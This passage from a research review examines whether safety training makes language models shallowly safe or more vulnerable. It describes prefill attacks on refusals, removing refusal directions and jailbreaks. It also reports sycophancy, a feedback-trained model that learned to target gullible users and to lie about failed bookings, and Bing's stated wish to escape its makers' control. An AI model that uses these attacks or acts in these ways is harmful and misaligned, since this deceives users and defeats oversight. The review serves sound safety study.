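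Their account also predicts a weakness that protecting the opening wouldn't fix. The researchers placed a short piece of a harmful answer inside a refusal that was already under way, and the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time. They then compared three kinds of further training for the Llama model, using 25 tokens of harmful text in each attack:

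| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Refusals that follow harmful text at varied positions | 6.5% | 2.7% |

The last method also lowered the success rate of adversarial triggers from 34.5% to 2.5% on a different test. That comparison was with the original chat model, so additional safety training of any kind might have produced some of the improvement.

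Autoregressive consistency offers limited support for Nardo's idea that a model easily turns bad and then stays bad. It explains how one harmful passage can lead to more, but it also makes refusals persist. A base model that starts with a refusal usually keeps refusing, even though it has had no safety training.

Shallow training may also affect which requests a model refuses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, argue that models learn "refusal shortcuts", memorising surface patterns that call for a refusal instead of working out whether a request is harmful. Such a model could miss a harmful request in unfamiliar wording and refuse a harmless one that sounds alarming. To correct this, they use reinforcement learning that has a model reason about safety before answering, rewards refusals of harmful requests and penalises refusals of harmless ones. They report that fewer than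 200 training steps made models more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks and reduced needless refusals.

### Toxic components that training bypassed

Token probabilities show where a model's output changed, but not what happened to the parts of the model that produced the old output. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for those parts in GPT-2 medium, a small base model. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 units, and each unit adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state when it is active. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the internal state, then picked the 128 units whose output most strongly matched the direction the classifier associated with toxicity. Several of these units made insults or obscenities more likely.

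They then used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. On 1,199 openings that tend to produce extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the model's parameters, including the toxic units, barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activated the toxic units.

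To check this explanation, the researchers made just seven of the toxic units easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its level before DPO, and the model's general ability to predict text didn't get worse. This is some evidence against the idea that DPO strengthened the toxic behaviour beneath the surface, since that might have pushed the score well above its old level. But the test is limited because it changed the parameters of only seven units, without fully undoing DPO or trying to prompt the model into toxic speech.

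Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the changes so small and widespread. Wei and colleagues also blame this penalty for leaving safety in competition with text prediction. Both suggestions fit Su and colleagues' argument about the pull of the starting model, but neither group tested the effect of changing λ.

### One direction for refusal

Safety training also has to teach a chat model to recognise and decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, some trained with preference methods and others only with fine-tuning. In each model, they found one direction in the internal activity that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer most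 of the harmful requests they had previously refused. The models refused harmless requests when the direction was added, and one warned that yoga could be dangerous.

The intervention had little effect on the models' other abilities, which suggests that refusal was a fairly separate addition. But the single direction wasn't always the only protection. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 79.9% of HarmBench requests harmfully without a protective prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one.

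Removing a direction requires access to a model's internals, which users of most public chatbots don't have. But prompts may have a similar effect. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial triggers weakened the refusal direction's signal as it passed through the model. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), later work by Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it. That fits a failure of the refusal mechanism better than a change to a character with different values, although researchers have also found persona features that respond to some jailbreaks.

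### Revisions from 2026

Later studies confirm that simple interventions can control refusal, but they have not shown that refusal has only one internal form. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

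Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core and that additional features determine their style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusals made for lack of knowledge and those made for safety.

At least one newer model doesn't fit the original result. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the most promising direction from OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing another direction stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model's output incoherent.

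Studies also disagree about how much of its network a model needs to refuse requests. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of two safety-trained models into matching models without that safety training. Copying the MLP layers, which process each token's internal state separately, restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Layers 8 to 11 were the most useful group of MLP layers in all six searches. However, copying more parts sometimes reduced refusals. Most of the tests also used only 30 requests.

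By contrast, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that reproducing most of the refusal direction's effect required between 28% and 48% of the relevant components in four models. These results can be compatible if a model has several sets of components, each enough to produce refusals. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) supports this possibility. Two methods of choosing the most important 1% of neurons produced sets that overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet editing either set could make a model refuse. The sets for hate speech and crime overlapped far more with each other than with those for medical and legal requests, so refusals of hateful and dangerous requests may partly share a mechanism.

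The concentration of refusal in a few directions may come from the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links it to the repeated opening phrases that Qi and colleagues noticed. Labunets measures the variety in the first tokens of the training refusals as

1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The measure is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common. When all refusals share a first token, the training signal at that position tends to push the model in one shared direction. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, refusals with more varied openings tended to be harder to remove by deleting a single direction. Uniform openings would explain why the same models have both shallow refusals and a single refusal direction, though a larger model might behave differently.

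Developers can also deliberately spread refusal across more of a model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that left three models with four to six directions each, any one of which could cause a substantial number of refusals. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually switched off the neurons most important for safety while training four models to refuse without them. The models became more resistant to internal tampering and to a wide range of jailbreak prompts, even though the training included no jailbreak prompts. This is some of the best evidence that concentrating refusal in a few parts of a model contributes to its vulnerability to jailbreak prompts.

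### Thin correction and added vulnerability

These studies suggest that safety training often makes only shallow changes to a model. It can leave toxic components intact, mainly change the first few tokens of a response, and depend on a small part of the network. The effects of earlier training on text prediction can also persist after safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose original training data included more positive writing about AI still behaved better after all the models had gone through the same SFT and DPO, which included more than 150,000 safety examples.

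The shallowness of safety training's changes explains why a model can still produce harmful speech, but not how it could produce harmful speech that its base model wouldn't produce under the same prompt. Competing objectives are the clearest explanation for that. For example, InstructGPT is more toxic than its base model when told to be toxic. Likelihood displacement can also add harmful behaviour, but through a fault in the training signal. A predictable refusal phrase is an obvious target for attackers, but getting past it mostly exposes behaviour that the model had before safety training.

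Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared trained models with their base models, which most of the other studies didn't do. They trained three base models in three ways: SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They gave every version the same 2,000 jailbreak prompts.

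| Attack success rate | Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

All nine trained models were safer than their base models under attack and on a second test that mixed plain requests with six kinds of jailbreak. SFT alone gave only modest protection against the 2,000 jailbreaks, as expected if it makes only a shallow change to the model. ORPO did better, which is consistent with the idea that keeping a model close to its starting point preserves harmful responses, but ORPO also used different training data. Most of the trained models also refused many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

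The training method also changed how the models represented refusal internally. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but built up gradually after training with reasoning. No method made refusals spread out and easy for developers to adjust while reducing general ability only slightly.

These results are evidence against the idea that safety training generally makes models more vulnerable. However, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and their figures are averages over many prompts. Some prompts could still elicit harmful speech more easily after training, especially those with complicated instructions that a base model can't follow. Finding them would require comparing the base and trained models on each prompt separately.

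## Studies of agreement-seeking and conspiracy claims

A model trained with RLHF might produce more harmful speech than its base model when a user states a false or hateful belief, even if it doesn't take on an opposite character. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and RLHF then makes agreement more likely. A user who insists that the moon landings were fake has indicated which answer would please them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to say what it predicts the user wants to hear.

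### From a slight preference to a strong habit

The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how this could happen. Suppose that every response endorsing a user's false belief scores b points above every response that doesn't. Then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before training × exp(b/λ)

This is the earlier formula for suppressed behaviour with the sign of the reward gap reversed. If the reward model predicts that 55% of raters will prefer the agreeing response, b is about 0.2. With λ at 0.1, a starting model that agrees 20% of the time will agree 65% of the time after training. With a weak KL penalty, a bias that is hard to notice in individual ratings can therefore become the model's usual behaviour.

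In practice, some agreeing responses score well and others badly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on whether agreement and reward go together in the starting model's responses. When training changes the model only slightly, their condition amounts to:

change in agreement ≈ (1/λ) · p · (1 − p) · (average reward when agreeing − average reward otherwise)

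Here p is the starting model's probability of agreeing. Agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than other responses, even if many of them score badly. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops agreement from increasing. It is a penalty on agreeing responses, which would be 0.2 points in the example above. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

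This mechanism can make a trained model worse than its starting model under the same prompt, which is the strongest sense of "more vulnerable". This happens only if the bias towards agreement outweighs everything else raters care about. If a hateful response gains 0.2 points for agreeing with the user and loses 3 points for being hateful, training still makes it rarer. The mechanism is therefore a greater concern for plausible conspiracy theories, which raters may not recognise as false, than for open hate speech.

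### Early evidence from Anthropic

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which Nardo and Wolf both cited, includes early tests of sycophancy. The researchers used language models to write many test questions, then compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration.

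In the sycophancy tests, invented users described themselves and their views, then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models agreed with these users more often, but RLHF made little difference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. It also mentions a 2023 rerun of one test on OpenAI's base models, which found little or no sycophancy. The early evidence therefore didn't establish that RLHF caused the agreement, and strong political views are not in themselves hateful.

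*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human ratings encourage sycophancy. The researchers first found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. The researchers then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, and used these features to predict which response the raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

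A further test used 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for comment. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing response, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction came without any explanation. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up.

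Using this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it, and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage. When the researchers instead used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often and were less likely to shift towards the user's belief. Feedback can therefore reward correction as well as agreement, and the balance depends on the details of training.

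### Agreement before and after training

Yao and colleagues provide a more recent comparison that includes base models. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from text prediction to release. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". For questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, they measured two quantities:

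lead = log P(the model's own answer) − log P(the suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and the suggestion gives a push of 1.5. The answer changes. If training raises the lead to 5 and the push to 3, the suggestion moves the model twice as far, but the answer stays the same. Counting only changed answers would wrongly make the suggestion seem to have less influence on the trained model than on the base model.

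Real models showed a similar pattern. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so trained models switched answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion influenced them at least as much. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore came from text prediction, though training often strengthened it.

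When a user instead objected after a correct answer, without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept the answer. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers of equal certainty. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

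This is one of the clearest examples of a trained model behaving worse than its base model under the same prompt. But preference training isn't solely responsible, because the weakness was already present after SFT. It was greatest at that stage in the Tülu 3 family, where DPO then reduced it, but it grew at every stage in OLMo 2. Base models may also keep their answers partly because they tend to continue a text as it began, rather than because they weigh the objection properly.

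The experiment mainly used exam-style questions and models with seven or eight billion parameters, so it doesn't show that users can persuade a model to produce hate speech. A model may also change its answer for reasons other than flattery. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviours, and that researchers don't measure how people perceive the responses. Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions.

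### Training on users' own ratings

A model trained on ordinary users' ratings can learn which users reward which responses, because users reveal things about themselves in their conversations. Paid raters usually judge conversations that don't reveal anything about them. Companies have a commercial reason to use user ratings, and OpenAI had added them to the training of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

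Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users and rate each conversation positively or negatively. After each round, they trained Llama to produce more responses like the well-rated ones and fewer like the others, then collected new conversations.

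The users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky action or answers to political questions. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use, theft or violence, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage these acts and even explain how to carry them out. It often agreed with users' political views before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme ones. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

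At first, all the users gave ratings that rewarded such behaviour. In a more realistic version of the emotional-support setting, only 2% did, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while still behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It could also target these users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them.

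A susceptible user's way of writing can therefore act like an unintended backdoor trigger, eliciting harmful responses because of how the model was trained. But this effect depends on rewards for harmful responses, which the researchers designed the simulated users to give. Real users may reward harm less consistently.

The attempted fixes had limited success. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini identify harmful conversations, which they then removed or used as negative examples. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this method was clearly best. In the booking setting, removing conversations with lies stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking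 instead.

Standard tests could also miss the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful responses, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and on Gehman and colleagues' toxicity test. A company that looked only at average scores could conclude that its chatbot was safe while the chatbot was harming a small group of users.

### Friendlier models and false claims

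Training can also encourage agreement without anyone rating responses. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026), researchers used SFT, not reinforcement learning, to train five chat models to sound warmer. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot responses to be more empathetic and informal while keeping their meaning, and the five models learned to imitate the rewrites.

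| Test | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports rises of 10 to 30 percentage points, more than the average rise on any of the four tests. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when those users also expressed an emotion. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026), warm models cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings and on what happened to Hitler.

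Several controls suggest that warmth caused the rise in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models' error rates changed little or fell. Warm models wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed about the same, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score. Telling the original models to be warm also raised errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

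The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A model can therefore become more likely to support a false claim without becoming more likely to give dangerous instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and inaccuracy might come from human conversations, where people soften unwelcome truths, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also started with models that had already been through post-training, so it can't show how those models compared with their base models.

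### How chatbots answer conspiracy questions

If a preference for agreement controlled chatbots' answers, chatbots should support a conspiracy theory more when a question assumes it is true than when the question is neutral. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) tested seven chatbots or chatbot modes on nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. Posing as a casually curious user, they asked some questions that assumed a theory was true, such as why the CIA killed John F. Kennedy, and some neutral ones, such as why people think someone staged the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

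The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of their answers to leading questions and 73% of their answers to neutral ones. They avoided taking a position in 14% of answers to leading questions and 18% of answers to neutral ones. These differences are small, and sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern. But FitzGerald and colleagues asked no follow-up questions, so they couldn't observe the capitulation under pushback that Yao and colleagues measured.

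The topic made a larger difference. Chatbots disapproved most often of questions about the "Great Replacement", a racist theory about a plot to replace white populations, and about false claims that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. They were much more willing to present theories about Kennedy's assassination and the official account as equally credible. The product also mattered. The "Fun Mode" of xAI's Grok-2 Mini often downplayed the seriousness of conspiracy theories and directed users to material promoting them, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided many political questions.

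A model might also favour conspiratorial ideas when no user has expressed an opinion. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) reports that language models moderately agreed with general statements that nothing happens by coincidence and that the truth is hidden from the public, but tended to reject other beliefs, such as those about UFOs. The survey items contained no cue from a user, so agreement with a user's stated belief can't explain the results. The results don't show whether the tendency came from text prediction or later training.

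### Chatbots that promote or correct conspiracy theories

Many chatbots will argue for a conspiracy theory if told to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot had instructions to argue either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

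A version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, trying to do so in 97% of conversations, and raised belief by 11.9 points. Its safety training therefore gave little protection against such requests. Telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise to 4.6 points, partly because it then sometimes argued against the theory instead.

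The researchers also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote a theory | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. All four models are commercial chatbots that went through post-training, so GPT-5.2's result shows that such training doesn't inevitably make a model willing to promote conspiracy theories. The experiment doesn't show which part of GPT-5.2's training made the difference. It also tests whether models obey an explicit instruction rather than whether they tend to agree with users.

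The participants' ratings of the chatbots are more directly relevant to sycophancy. In the two experiments with ordinary and unrestricted GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. Training a model on such ratings could reward it for promoting false beliefs. However, the paper also reports a pooled analysis of all four experiments in which chatbots that argued against the theory received higher overall ratings. This conflicts with the separate results and with the paper's discussion.

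Chatbots can also correct people who already believe a conspiracy theory. In a 2024 experiment described by FitzGerald and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in particular theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conversations would work soon after an event, when little evidence was available. The study recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and 1,042 with conspiratorial views about the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

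Conversations with a chatbot told to reduce these beliefs lowered them by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. The chatbot reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more, respectively, than a fixed list of facts did. With so little known about the Trump gunman, the chatbot relied less on factual arguments than in conversations about older theories, and more on questions and reminders to be cautious while facts were missing.

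The later effects were mixed. Two months after the attempt on Trump, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a new mass shooting, although general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower. In both experiments, the chatbot was told to challenge users, so the results show that it can correct a false belief but not how often it would do so without that instruction.

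## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Much of the early case for the Waluigi effect came from public failures of commercial chatbots, but the causes of these failures are hard to separate. A public chatbot combines a trained model with a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), text from the conversation or the web, and often filters that block harmful messages. Any of these can contribute to hateful or conspiratorial output, so a failure is evidence against feedback training only if the other parts don't explain it.

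### Microsoft's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, to its search engine Bing. Users soon published conversations in which it turned hostile, and Nardo cited Sydney as evidence that a bad character, once it appears, never leaves. *RealHarm* (Lejeune, Liu and colleagues), a collection of publicly reported chatbot failures, reprints several of these conversations with the users' messages.

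In the longest conversation, a user raised the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people repress, and asked Bing to describe its own without holding back. Bing gave a definition based on web search results, then listed wishes to break its rules and escape its makers' control, adding that this was "not the real me". It declined at first to name destructive acts that would satisfy its shadow self, but after the user called the question hypothetical, it listed hacking, spreading propaganda and manipulating people. Later it asked to change the subject, and when the user kept pressing, it called the user manipulative and demanded to be left alone.

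The user had supplied the dark character and encouraged it over 14 messages. A model that hadn't been trained to be polite might have played along just as readily, so the conversation doesn't show that such training made the opposite character easier to reach. The hostility also didn't last. In another excerpt, apparently from later in the same conversation, the user agrees to try a lighter topic and Bing cheerfully names its favourite Microsoft and OpenAI employees.

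Nardo's account better fits a different conversation, in which a user got Bing to reveal parts of its system prompt. These included instructions to keep the name Sydney secret and to be positive and engaging. A model might treat such rules as part of a story and continue that story, but that would be an effect of the prompt, not of RLHF.

Microsoft said at the time that sessions of 15 or more questions could draw Bing away from its intended tone, and it limited the length of conversations. This explanation fits the shadow-self conversation but does not identify what in the model caused the problem. Observers also disagreed about how much RLHF the model had received. If it had received little, Sydney is mainly an example of too little feedback training and a poor example of harm caused by such training.

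### Conspiracy stories from ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a better test in one respect, because OpenAI had certainly trained it with RLHF. In *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, a February 2023 post on the Communications of the ACM blog, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described how people had got around that training. In January, a software engineer, Shawn Oakley, had got ChatGPT to produce conspiracy theories about major political figures. By February he had also got it to write vaccine misinformation backed by invented studies. He then asked it to play a character without rules, and it gave an account of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol in the style of the QAnon conspiracy movement.

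Marcus called the prompts "quite involved" and withheld most of the text, so readers can't tell how many attempts failed or run the same prompts on a base model. Marcus blames superficial safeguards that depend on the wording of a request instead of an understanding of harm, but this explanation doesn't come from an investigation by OpenAI.

That is a criticism of RLHF for doing too little. Marcus wrote that RLHF was the only thing keeping ChatGPT from being even more toxic, and contrasted it with Galactica, a Meta model that had produced antisemitic text with almost no effort from users before Meta withdrew it in November 2022. The comparison is loose because the models came from different companies and had different training data, but it suggests that ChatGPT's training made conspiracy stories harder to obtain, though a determined user still could.

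### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), written by US senators, reports that in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, endorsed violence against Jews and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

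These posts followed changes to Grok's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In its apology, xAI blamed a separate update, live for 16 hours, which contained old code and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the instructions involved told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should understand the tone and context of posts.

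xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Its first response had been less clear about this. As Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company said then that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted, and that feedback from X's users helped it to update the model. Czopek concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably both played a part.

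Whether instructions lead to hate speech also depends on how the model responds to them. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Training on feedback can make a model more compliant, as InstructGPT showed when it was told to be toxic. But a base model could also have continued a thread of extremist posts in the same style.

The case doesn't fit Nardo's rule well. xAI told Grok to be blunt and offensive, and Grok went much too far in that direction, whereas a Waluigi would have done the opposite of what it was told. Grok might still have reversed values from its earlier training, but to show this, xAI would have to run the same instructions and threads on the model at several stages of training. Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok on 4 July. If that version also included new training, even a comparison with the previous week's Grok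 couldn't separate the effects of the new training from those of the new instructions.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the clearest public case in which a company blamed its own feedback training. Even without a jailbreak, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and then restored the previous version.

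OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

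The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose that the main signal scores a flattering response 1 point below an honest one, while users' ratings score it 2 points above. If training gives the main signal 60% of the weight and users' ratings 40%, the combined gap is

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

With λ at 0.5, a model that initially flatters users 20% of the time would do so about 3% of the time after training on the main signal alone, and about 27% of the time after training on the mixture. The main signal still penalises flattery as much as before, but in the mixture it has too little weight to offset the users' feedback.

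OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect if the problem came from what users reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

This case is better evidence than the others because OpenAI knew what it had changed and could compare the update with the previous version. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once. The problems it described were also flattery and bad advice, not hate speech. As in Williams and colleagues' more extreme experiments with simulated users, the feedback rewarded the wrong thing, which explains the behavior without a hidden opposite.

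### What publicity leaves out

People share a chatbot's failures far more often than its uneventful answers, and popular products have more chances to fail. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million turned hateful, ChatGPT would produce 500 hateful conversations a week. A chatbot with 5 million users and a failure rate 20 times as high would produce only 100, so the safer product would supply five times as many screenshots of failures.

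Screenshots also rarely show whether a jailbreak was serious. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic now rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find, so a single shocking reply can be real and still score low on all four.

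Products can also change before researchers have time to investigate. The code xAI blamed was in use for 16 hours before the company removed it. OpenAI did not announce its April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A researcher who repeats a prompt a week later may be testing a different model, a different system prompt or a new filter, and usually can't tell which.

Lior Rokach and Michael Fire of Ben Gurion University found that a jailbreak based on one that appeared online in late 2024 worked on several leading chatbots. Many chatbots were still vulnerable seven months later, according to Tech.co's *Study* (2025). This suggests that companies were slow to fix the weakness, but it doesn't show whether safety training created it.

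### Extremist and hateful output in 2026

Tests with planned prompts also count the safe answers, so they avoid the bias of publicity. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys. Eight would help plan violent attacks, and only Claude reliably discouraged such attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

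Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, has run larger tests. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that in the pilot, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that a later run covered more than 130 AI systems and hundreds of prompts, and that 60% of the systems failed. The first figure is a share of responses and the second is a share of systems, so they don't show a decline in safety. They also don't show what the same models would have done before safety training.

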